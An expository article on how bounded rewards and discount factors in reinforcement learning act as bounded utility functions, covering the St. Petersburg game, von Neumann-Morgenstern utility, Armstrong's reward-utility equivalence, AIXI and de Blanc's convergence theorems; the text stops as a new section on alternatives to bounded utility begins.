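# Bounded rewards and discounting as utility bounds in reinforcement learning

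## What does a reinforcement learner maximise, and why must the sum be finite?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a numerical measure of how well it is doing. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. At each time step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. Engineers use this method to train programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions in ordinary language. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, but the stream of rewards may never end, and its sum may not be finite. The usual ways of keeping the sum finite resemble what is now called bounded utility, an idea that economists and philosophers have argued over since the eighteenth century.

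### A machine with two levers

Suppose an agent pulls one of a machine's two levers at each time step, forever. Each pull of the left lever pays 1 coin, and each pull of the right lever pays 2.

A history is the record of what the agent did and received (right, 2, right, 2, left, 1, and so on). A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. "Always left" and "always right" are two policies. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole history, and the value of a policy is its expected return, the probability-weighted average of the returns it could lead to. This machine's payments don't depend on chance, so each of these two policies has a value equal to its return. If the right lever paid 0 or 4 on the toss of a fair coin, returns would differ from run to run, but the expected payment per pull would still be 2.

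Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, builds on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In chess the rewards might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In a maze they might be −1 for every step before the exit, which encourages the agent to reach the exit quickly.

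On the two-lever machine, always pulling right is clearly better than always pulling left, because after n steps it has earned 2n coins rather than n. But both totals grow without limit, so both returns are infinite, and the sum gives no reason to choose one lever over the other. A policy of pulling left for a million steps and then switching to right also has an infinite return. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) state in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that two infinite values cannot be compared.

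Policies can be ranked without a finite total by comparing their running totals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) counts one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total never falls below the other's. This ranks the right lever above the left, because its running total is higher at every step, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose a third lever pays 2, 0, 0, 2 in an endless cycle, while the left lever pays a steady 1. The third lever's lead runs +1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so each policy keeps falling behind the other and neither ranks as at least as good. The method is also difficult to use in practice, because most learning algorithms store an estimate of value and correct it, which requires the value to be a number.

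### Discounting and the geometric bound

The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The discounted return is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

How large can this get? Suppose every reward lies between 0 and some number R, which is a per-step bound. The largest possible return comes from receiving R at every step, so the question reduces to the sum of the weights. Write S for the first n of them:

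S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying by γ shifts every term one place along, so subtracting γS from S cancels everything except the first term and the last: S − γS = 1 − γⁿ. Hence S = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to nothing when γ is below 1, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The discounted return can therefore never exceed

R/(1 − γ).

The bound R/(1 − γ) is 100R for γ = 0.99 and 1,000R for γ = 0.999. On the two-lever machine with γ = 0.99, always left is worth 100 and always right is worth 200, so always right ranks higher, as it should. If rewards can also be negative, with sizes up to R, the same argument shows that the return lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this standard lemma in its two-sided form. Many theorists also multiply the return by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single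 reward (1 and 2 for the two levers) and doesn't change any comparison between policies.

Sutton and Barto require the rewards to be bounded because discounting alone does not guarantee a finite return. If γ is 0.99 but the rewards grow by 2 per cent a step, each term of the sum is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the one before it, so the terms grow and the discounted return is infinite.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, a coin 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a coin now, and a coin 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. This is rough, because at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold only 63 per cent of the total weight. Reaching 99 per cent takes 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement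 Learning* (2016) defines the horizon exactly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For a constant discount factor, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up.

Dewanto and Gallagher recall an identity from the theory of dynamic programming: the expected discounted return equals the expected plain sum of rewards in a world that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after every step, whatever the agent does. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore chooses its levers as it would if the machine had a 1% chance of shutting down after each pull. Such a machine lasts 100 pulls on average. Depending on the length of a step, 100 steps could take under seven seconds, for a program that acts fifteen times a second, or more than three months, for one that acts once a day.

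### Other routes to a finite number

When rewards are bounded, discounting by a constant factor keeps the total finite, and so does any other sequence of time weights with a finite sum, called a summable discount. Three other methods for this recur in the literature.

If an agent acts for at most T steps and each reward lies between 0 and R, the plain sum of rewards is at most R × T. Games and trips through a maze come in separate runs, called episodes, but this bounds the sum only if the length of an episode is limited. In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright and can earn +1 for every step without a fall. Each episode lasts until the pole falls, so an agent that never failed would have an infinite return.

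The average-reward criterion is the expected total reward over the first n steps, divided by n, in the limit as n goes to infinity. Dewanto and Gallagher trace it to Howard's 1960 work. If each reward lies between 0 and R, so does the average.

A bound on the total limits the sum of rewards over any history, however long, without restricting when the rewards arrive. Tasks with a goal are the simplest case. In the goal tasks of *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), an episode earns a total of 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

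All of these give finite numbers on the two-lever machine, but they rank policies differently. The table adds the procrastinating policy that pulls left for the first million steps.

| Objective | Always left | Always right | Left for a million steps, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 100, to more than 4,000 decimal places |
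| Sum over the first 50 steps | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total capped at 1,000 coins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A million wasted steps do not change the long-run average reward. An improvement that lasts forever adds almost nothing to the discounted sum if it starts a million steps from now. Under the cap, even the two original policies tie, because each eventually collects its 1,000 coins. An engineer who chooses one of these methods only to make the sum converge is therefore also choosing how much delay matters, and perhaps how much reward is enough.

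### Utility, and what it means for it to be bounded

Decision theorists start with an agent's preferences and ask when numbers can represent them. The preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For a reinforcement learner, the natural outcome is a whole history, so each policy in a given environment determines a lottery over histories.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues restate it for histories, with four conditions on preferences:

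- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

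An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes, called its utility function, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Scaling a return by 1 − γ therefore leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

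Utility in this sense measures attitudes to gambles, and it need not be proportional to the number of coins. Suppose 0 coins have utility 0 and 20 coins have utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between 10 coins for certain and a 70 per cent chance of 20, then 10 coins have utility 0.7. For an agent that maximises expected coins, they would have utility 0.5.

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite numbers. Those numbers are a matter of convention, since rescaling the function changes them. But no positive affine transformation makes an unbounded function bounded, so whether a function is bounded is not a matter of convention. An unbounded function need not assign infinite utility to any outcome. If utility equals the number of coins, for example, every outcome has a finite utility, but utility has no upper limit.

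Agents with bounded and unbounded utility make different choices. Suppose an agent's utility for n coins is n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A hundred coins have a utility of 0.5, so the agent will take a hundred for certain over a 49 per cent chance of any number of coins. An agent whose utility equals the number of coins will give up a certain hundred for a one-in-a-million chance of anything over a hundred million.

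### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest argument for bounding utility comes from a game of chance. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The prize is $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many outcomes adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price for a single game, even though the game pays $4 or less three times in four.

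According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramér answered it in 1728 with a bound. Cramér wrote that a sensible man would get no more pleasure from a vast sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. If winnings above 2²⁴ dollars (about 16.8 million) add no value, the first 24 possible outcomes contribute $1 each, all the rest together contribute another $1, and the game is worth only $25.

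Cramér also suggested a less drastic fix, as did Daniel Bernoulli, whose 1738 paper in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy gave the game its name. They proposed that each extra coin adds less utility than the one before, but that utility has no upper limit. Bernoulli used the logarithm. This makes expected utility finite in the original game, but not in some games whose prizes grow faster. If utility is the base-2 logarithm and the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, then the utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is again infinite. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that such a game can be constructed for any utility function without an upper limit, so only a bound rules out every game of this type. The economist Kenneth Arrow later recommended bounded utility for this reason.

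Sources differ on whether the axioms already imply that utility is bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that they do, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version among others, because continuity fails if some prize has infinite utility. That argument rules out infinite utilities, but it doesn't show that finite utilities have an upper bound. Bowling and colleagues state the theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Over those lotteries, an agent whose utility equals its number of coins satisfies all four axioms, even though its utility has no upper bound. This form of the theorem doesn't cover the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes. Deriving a bound requires a further assumption, such as a stronger continuity condition or a requirement that lotteries like this one also have finite values.

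The game fails in the same way as the agent whose rewards grew by 2 per cent a step. The weights, whether probabilities or discounts, have a finite sum, but the quantities they multiply grow fast enough to make the total infinite. Bounding those quantities makes the total finite. Engineers, however, bound the reward at each step, while philosophers bound the value of a whole history, and it remains an open question when a bound on rewards amounts to a bound on the value of histories. The question is most acute for idealised agents such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every computable environment at once. Philosophers also object that bounded utility makes agents timid, ready to refuse enormous gains over a small risk to what they already have. Whether a learner with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 must behave that way is also an open question.

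## Does a bound on each reward make the agent's utility bounded?

A bound on each reward does not by itself bound the utility of a whole history, because a history can contain any number of rewards. Whether utility is bounded also depends on how the agent combines the rewards. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let the agent's utility for a history be the quantity whose expected value it maximises, whether that is a plain sum, a weighted sum or an average. No history can then have higher utility than one with a reward of 1 at every step. The table shows the utility of such a history under each objective, where H is a fixed limit on the number of steps and t counts the steps from 1.

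| Objective | Value of a reward of 1 at every step | Bounded utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, no limit on length | infinite | No |
| Plain sum, episodes that always end but have no fixed limit | the length of the episode, however long | No |
| Plain sum over at most H steps | H | Yes |
| Discounted sum with a constant γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Weighted sum with weights 1/t | infinite | No |
| Weighted sum with weights 1/t² | π²/6, about 1.64 | Yes |
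| Average reward | 1 | Yes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every outcome a finite utility, so the plain sum of rewards isn't a utility function over endless histories, where it may not be finite. If every episode ends, the sum is always finite, but it can still be unbounded. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that flips a coin and stops at the first heads. If each flip gives a reward of 1, every finished episode has a finite return, but there is no upper limit on how large that return can be.

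The expected return of that agent is only 2, because long runs of tails are rare. Unbounded utility can therefore have a finite expectation. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent walking along a cliff path where the "discount" factor is above 1. Later rewards on the path count for more, and an agent that stayed on it forever would collect an infinite return. But at each step the agent has an even chance of slipping off. If the factor were 1.5, each further step would add three-quarters as much to the expected return as the step before, so the value of trying to stay on the path would be finite.

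If each reward is bounded, weighting the reward at step t by 1/t² guarantees that the agent's utility is bounded, but weighting it by 1/t does not. With weights of 1/t, a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 14.4 after a million steps and passes 100 only after about 1.5 × 10⁴³ steps, but it eventually passes every number. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) tabulates several sequences near the border between finite and infinite sums. The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) add up to exactly 1. Any power of t that shrinks faster than 1/t has a finite sum, as do the weights 1/(t ln² t), which add up to about 2.1 if they start at step 2.

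Average reward stays between 0 and 1, but it may not exist. Hutter's example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average falls to a third at the end of every run of 0s and rises to about two-thirds at the end of every run of 1s, so it has no limit. Assigning a utility to such a history requires a convention, such as taking the lower of the two values.

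Some tasks limit the total reward even when the objective doesn't discount it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the undiscounted infinite sum only for environments in which the absolute values of the rewards have a finite sum on every history, and calls that set of environments restrictive. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes planning problems in which every action has a cost and the agent can collect the goal reward at most once. Total reward in these problems can't exceed the goal reward, but it has no lower limit, since an agent that never reaches the goal keeps accumulating costs.

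Limiting the total reward and limiting each reward also differ in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concerns a theoretical test that scores an agent across all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. A tester cannot know whether a given environment will stay within that limit. A limit on each reward is easier to enforce, because the tester can check each reward as it arrives. With discounting, the tester can also stop once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 can add at most 0.0043 to the return.

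### A St. Petersburg game played in time

The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value because its prizes have no upper limit. A cap on each reward rules out giving those prizes all at once, but the same game can be rebuilt by giving larger prizes as longer sequences of capped rewards.

Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 at every step and lasts 2ⁿ steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Half of all episodes then last 2 steps, a quarter last 4, and an eighth last 8. Each possible length adds 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expected undiscounted sum of rewards, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the expected sum is infinite even though no reward exceeds 1. An agent that maximises the expected sum would choose one such episode over a guaranteed episode of a billion steps with the same reward per step.

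With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode of L steps is worth (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ), which is close to L when L is small and levels off at 100 when L is large. Episodes of 2 steps still contribute nearly 1 (0.995) to the expectation. Episodes of 64 steps contribute 0.74, those of 512 steps 0.19, and all episodes of 1,024 steps or more about 0.2 in total. The expected return is about 6.8, well below the upper bound of 100, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed episode of seven steps to the game.

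Raising γ to 0.999 increases the ceiling tenfold, to 1,000, but the game's value rises only to about 10.1. The value grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of 1/(1 − γ), so it increases without bound as γ approaches 1, but very slowly.

This game cannot occur in an environment with finitely many states and actions where every policy eventually reaches an end. In such an environment, there is some number of steps within which the agent has at least a fixed positive chance of finishing, wherever it starts. The probability that an episode lasts beyond L steps therefore shrinks geometrically as L grows, and the expected plain sum of rewards is finite for every policy. In the game, that probability falls only about as fast as 1/L, so the environment needs a memory that can grow without limit to keep count. Some computable environments have such a memory, which is one reason the problem returns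 for agents like AIXI.

Discounting without a cap on each reward would not be enough, even for the original game. Suppose the game has one toss per time step and pays the whole prize as a single reward when the coin lands heads. With prizes of 2ⁿ and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is exactly 100, but with prizes of 2.04ⁿ it is infinite again. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this kind of weakness in discounting agents.

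### What kind of bound discounting gives

There is a good case that an agent's utility is bounded in the standard reinforcement learning set-up, with bounded rewards and a summable discount, although people sometimes say that bounded reward is not the same as bounded utility. The discounted return gives every history a number between two fixed finite limits. The decision-theoretic definition of bounded utility requires only that such limits exist, wherever they come from. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the discounted sum of rewards as one example of a utility function on histories, finite or infinite.

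At γ = 0.99 no history is worth more than 100, so the agent prefers a history worth 50 for certain to a 49 per cent chance of any other history, however good. On this reading, which fits the definition, the slogan holds only for the rows marked "No" in the table.

The source of the bound still affects which gambles the agent takes. For example, two agents might each have utility that can never exceed 100. One maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.99. The other doesn't discount, and its utility for a total of N coins is 100N/(N + 100). This agent values each additional coin less as its total grows. Its first coin adds 0.99 to its utility, and its 901st adds less than 0.01. The discounting agent values an immediate coin at 1 however many it has collected, and values a coin less only if it arrives later.

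This makes the discounting agent risk-neutral in discounted reward. It is indifferent between a return of 50 for certain and a fair toss between 0 and 100. It will also give up a certain 98 for a 99 per cent chance of 100, even this close to the ceiling. (A designer who wants caution about the total has to apply a curve to the return itself, a separate device from discounting.)

An agent that is risk-neutral in discounted reward can be risk-averse in episode length. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a guaranteed 100-step episode is worth 63.4, while an even chance of 200 steps or none is worth 43.3. The agent therefore refuses the gamble, although the expected number of steps is the same.

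Yet for a single reward, the same agent prefers risk about when it arrives. A reward of 1 after 100 steps is worth 0.37. A fair coin toss between getting it immediately and getting it after 200 steps has the same average delay but is worth 0.57. Economists call this toss a time lottery. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) note that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer such a lottery to a certain date with the same average delay, and almost all the subjects in their incentivised experiment violated this. So discounting describes people poorly here, but an artificial agent that maximises expected discounted reward must prefer the lottery.

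### From rewards to utilities and back

In the online post *Utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examined whether bounded, discounted rewards always define a bounded utility function, and whether every bounded utility function can be turned into rewards. His reward function assigns a number to every finite history, so the reward at a given step can depend on everything that has happened so far. His utility function assigns a number to every complete world, including the agent's whole history. The agent collects rewards as it goes, but it never receives utility. It can only make some worlds more likely than others.

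Armstrong's first two theorems cover an agent that knows it will act for exactly n steps. For this agent, the utility of a world can be defined as the sum of the rewards along its history. Later actions cannot change the rewards already collected, so an agent that maximises this utility chooses the same policies as one that maximises future reward.

A utility function over histories can also be converted into rewards. After each step, the agent receives the change in expected utility, assuming it follows a fixed reference policy from then on and counting expected utility as 0 before the first step. Any reference policy works. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right lever twice, and the utility is 1 if it pulls right both times and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy is to toss a fair coin before each pull, pulling right first leaves a half chance of success, so the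 reward is 0.5. A second right pull makes success certain and earns another 0.5, while a left pull earns −0.5. If the first pull is left, both rewards are 0. In all four histories the rewards add up to the utility. If the reference policy is instead to always pull left, the first reward is always 0, and a second right pull after a right one earns 1. Many different reward functions can therefore express the same utility.

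The third theorem covers interactions of unlimited length. If the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted sum of rewards defines a bounded utility function. After m steps, the utility equals a constant set by past rewards plus γᵐ times the discounted value of future rewards. This is a positive affine transformation of the reward-maximiser's objective, so both agents again choose the same policies.

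The equivalence breaks down when converting utilities to rewards over an endless future. Armstrong's fourth theorem covers utility functions that "asymptotically ignore the future", meaning that the most the choice of policy from then on can change expected utility shrinks to zero as the history gets longer. For these functions the reference-policy trick still works, with each reward after m steps multiplied by γ⁻ᵐ to cancel the discount, but the resulting rewards may have no upper limit.

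The first counterexample is a utility function that depends on actions arbitrarily far in the future. An agent has two actions, a and b, and its utility is 1 if it chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. The reference policy is "always b". After any history, the expected utility under this policy is 0, so it never changes and every reward is 0. The rewards therefore give the agent no reason to choose a, although choosing a forever would give it the maximum utility. In the finite case, the reward at the last step made up the difference between total reward and utility, but here there is no last step.

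A better reference policy fixes this. With "always a" as the reference, the agent gets 1 for starting with a, nothing for continuing, and a penalty if it ever chooses b. The penalty has to cancel the initial reward after discounting, so it must grow over time. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for first choosing b at step 1,001 is about 23,000. No bounded reward function can represent this utility function, because with bounded rewards and a summable discount, two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same return. A million a's followed by a b would then have almost the same return as an endless run of a's, but their utilities are 0 and 1. A reward of 1 for each a and 0 for each b would still make "always a" the best policy, but it would rank a million a's followed by a b far above choosing b immediately, while the utility function treats these as equally bad.

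The agent in Armstrong's other counterexample does ignore the distant future. For some β between 0 and 1, its utility is the sum of βⁱ over every step i at which it chooses a, which is bounded. An agent that discounts by γ can reproduce this utility only if its reward for choosing a at step i is proportional to (β/γ)ⁱ, which grows without limit when β is larger than γ. (The post has this inequality backwards.) With β = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, the reward at step 1,000 must be about 8,500 times the reward at step 0.

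Setting γ equal to β would fix this example by making every reward 1, so Armstrong replaces βⁱ with 1/i². The utility is still bounded, by about 1.64, but no constant γ below 1 keeps the rewards bounded, because γ⁻ⁱ eventually outgrows i². At γ = 0.99, the required reward is 0.02 at step 1,000 and 134 at step 2,000. Bounded rewards can still express this utility if the agent weights them by 1/i² instead of using a constant discount factor, so the problem comes from combining bounded rewards with geometric discounting.

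Armstrong points out that all four theorems assume an agent that calculates its expected values exactly. An agent that only estimates them roughly may behave quite differently under two reward functions that are equivalent in theory. In the two-lever example, one reward function gives some feedback after the first pull, while the other gives none until the second.

An agent with a bounded utility function may still have no best policy. In a problem that Hutter describes, the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it first takes a certain action. The total never reaches 1, but waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains a similar example, and its general version of AIXI therefore requires a continuous utility function, meaning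 that two histories have utilities as close as you like if they agree for long enough. Bounded rewards with a summable discount always give a continuous utility function. In Hutter's problem with γ = 0.99, the agent does best by acting at step 10 or step 11, which tie.

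## Why do universal agents such as AIXI need bounded utility?

AIXI plans for every computable environment at once. Some of these environments give rewards for an astronomically long time, and unless individual rewards are bounded, others give astronomically large single rewards. Without a bound on utility, these environments make the expected value of every policy infinite or undefined, so AIXI has no basis for choosing an action.

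### How AIXI chooses an action

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides time into cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the string a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. An environment ν is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, based on the whole history and the latest action. It can be as simple as a lever that always gives a reward of 1, or it can depend on something the agent did a million cycles ago.

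An agent that knew its environment could calculate the best policy directly. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program can describe:

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 30-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 40-bit program. These weights are AIXI's universal prior, which Hutter adapted from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. They add up to at most 1, and no computable environment has a weight of zero. (Some programs stop producing percepts at some point, so the mixture can leave some probability unassigned. Theorists call this semimeasure loss.)

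At the start, the value of a policy under ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of environments that assigned them a low probability and raises the weight of the others.

Suppose only two environments are possible. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, whose program is three bits longer. The first environment then has a probability of 8/9 and the second 1/9. With γ = 0.99, always pulling left has a value of 50. Pulling right once reveals the environment. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps pulling right, for a total discounted reward of 100. If it is 0, the agent returns to the left lever, for a total of 49.5. The expected value of the test is about 55.1, so the agent pulls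 right, even though the right lever probably gives nothing. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because its calculation already includes the value of what it might learn.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior than AIXI, though AIXI doesn't earn the most reward in every environment. It therefore sets the upper limit on a measure of intelligence that scores agents by this expected reward. AIXI is a definition that no computer could run. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a program can't even find AIXI's choices through successive guesses that eventually settle, but it can do so for a version that accepts slightly less than the best value.

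### Why a best policy exists

AIXI is defined as the agent with the best policy, so it is undefined unless a best policy exists. Leike and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists for every environment in the class, and therefore also for the mixture of those environments. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a proof that shows what each assumption is for.

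Because the action and percept sets are finite, an agent can behave in only finitely many ways over any fixed number of steps. With two actions and two percepts, the first three steps contain seven decision points (one at step 1, two at step 2 and four at step 3), which allows 2⁷ = 128 ways of behaving. In an endless list of policies whose values approach the highest achievable level, some first action must recur infinitely often. Among the policies that share it, some pattern of behaviour at step 2 must also recur infinitely often. Repeating this for every later step picks out a single policy, and for any number of steps, policies from the list agree with it over that many steps.

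Because the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, this limiting policy reaches the highest level, as the list suggested. Two policies that agree for the first 1,000 steps can differ only in the rewards they receive afterwards, which at γ = 0.99 total at most 0.0043 after discounting. This difference shrinks toward zero as the policies agree for more steps.

Without these assumptions the argument can fail in several ways. For example, if there are infinitely many levers and the nth gives reward 1 − 1/n, no lever is best because each gives less than the next. Lattimore and Hutter note that in such cases the theory can usually use policies whose value is within some small margin ε of the supremum.

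Dropping the requirement that the discount weights have a finite sum causes a worse problem. Suppose an undiscounted agent can wait as long as it likes, and when it stops, it receives a reward of 1 per step for as many steps as it waited, then nothing. Stopping after k steps is worth k, and waiting forever is worth 0. No reward exceeds 1 and every policy has a finite value, but the values have no upper limit, so no policy is optimal or even within a fixed margin of optimal. To allow weights with an infinite sum, Lattimore and Hutter must restrict the environments to those where the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero.

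The finite percept set also bounds rewards. Each percept includes a reward, so finitely many percepts allow only finitely many rewards, one of which is the largest. Unbounded rewards would therefore require an infinite percept set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes rewards between 0 and 1 mainly for convenience, since another bounded range would work in most cases.

### An undiscounted sum of 0s and 1s

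Bounding each reward isn't enough for AIXI to compare policies. Suppose AIXI doesn't discount and every reward is 0 or 1. A very short program describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. This environment has positive weight in AIXI's prior and its rewards sum to infinity, so every policy has an infinite expected total reward and all policies tie.

Ignoring the environments with infinite totals doesn't solve the problem. Consider an environment that pays 1 for 4ⁿ steps and 0 from then on. Its program consists of a fixed part, say c bits long, and a description of the number n. A code that marks where the number ends needs about 2 log₂ n bits for this, so the environment's weight is at least about 2⁻ᶜ/n². Its contribution to the expected total is therefore at least about

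2⁻ᶜ × 4ⁿ/n².

The fixed part of the program only delays the divergence. Even if c were 1,000 bits, this contribution would exceed 1 once n passed about 510 and would keep growing with n. The expected total is again infinite, although each environment's total is finite. In the St. Petersburg game played over time, doubling an episode's length halved its probability. Here, adding 1 to n quadruples the episode's length but makes the program only a fraction of a bit longer.

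### De Blanc's theorems

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) models an environment as a computable function from actions to outcomes, both coded as whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many actions, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. De Blanc proves that if the utility of outcomes is computable, the expected utility of an untried action converges if and only if the utility is bounded.

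One direction is easy, because if utility never exceeds 100 in absolute value, neither does its average. The other direction uses a function B that grows faster than any computable function. If all programs are numbered, B(x) is the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives when run on the untried action. Some programs run forever and give no output, so B isn't computable. It resembles the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

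For every computable function f, B(x) exceeds f(x) infinitely often. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list. Some program, with number p, therefore outputs f(p) + 1, so B(p) is at least f(p) + 1. If B exceeded f only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function that B never exceeded. The same construction shows that no such function exists.

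De Blanc then turns each program with a record output N into an environment that matches every result the agent has seen so far. When the agent takes the untried action, this environment searches through the possible outcomes in order and returns the first whose utility has an absolute value of at least N. The search always ends because the utility function is computable and unbounded.

Because converting a program into its environment is mechanical, there is a computable function q such that every environment built from the first x programs has a prior weight of at least 1/q(x). Since q is computable, B(x) exceeds q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, some environment has a utility of at least B(x) and a weight of at least 1/q(x), so its term in the expected utility is at least 1 in size. The sum has infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge.

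de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, as AIXI does, with a utility function on endless sequences of percepts. Neither proof strictly needs the utility itself to be computable. In this one, it is enough that a program can give guaranteed minimum utilities from the opening stretch of a sequence, and that these minimums have no upper limit. For an undiscounted sum, the number of 1s so far is such a minimum. If utility is unbounded above in this way, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below, it is undefined.

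The environments in this proof yield the same utility whatever the agent does, so they affect every policy alike. Experience doesn't solve the problem either, because after a million steps de Blanc can construct new environments that match all million percepts and then yield an enormous utility. Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of these environments, since they predicted the data perfectly.

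### Discounting with unbounded rewards

Discounting solves the problem for AIXI when each reward is between 0 and 1, because no history can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). It doesn't solve the problem when individual rewards are unbounded. Discounting reduces the value of late rewards, but a program can describe an enormous reward at the next step as easily as one in the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 4ⁿ one step later is still worth 0.99 × 4ⁿ, and the environment that gives it has a weight of at least about 2⁻ᶜ/n².

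A finite alphabet of percepts does not bound utility if the agent reads rewards as strings of digits. Suppose the agent receives one digit per step, collects the reward when the number is complete, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A number with d digits takes d steps to arrive, so discounting multiplies its value by 0.99ᵈ, but the number can be nearly 10ᵈ. Its discounted value can therefore be nearly 9.9ᵈ, which grows without limit as d increases.

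Utility is bounded as long as the largest possible rewards, after discounting, have a finite sum, so the bound on rewards can change from step to step. For example, if the largest possible reward rises by 0.5 per cent a step and γ is 0.99, each discounted maximum is 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.99495 times the one before, so the sum is finite.

### Avoiding the theorem without a bound

De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy, but he lists three others.

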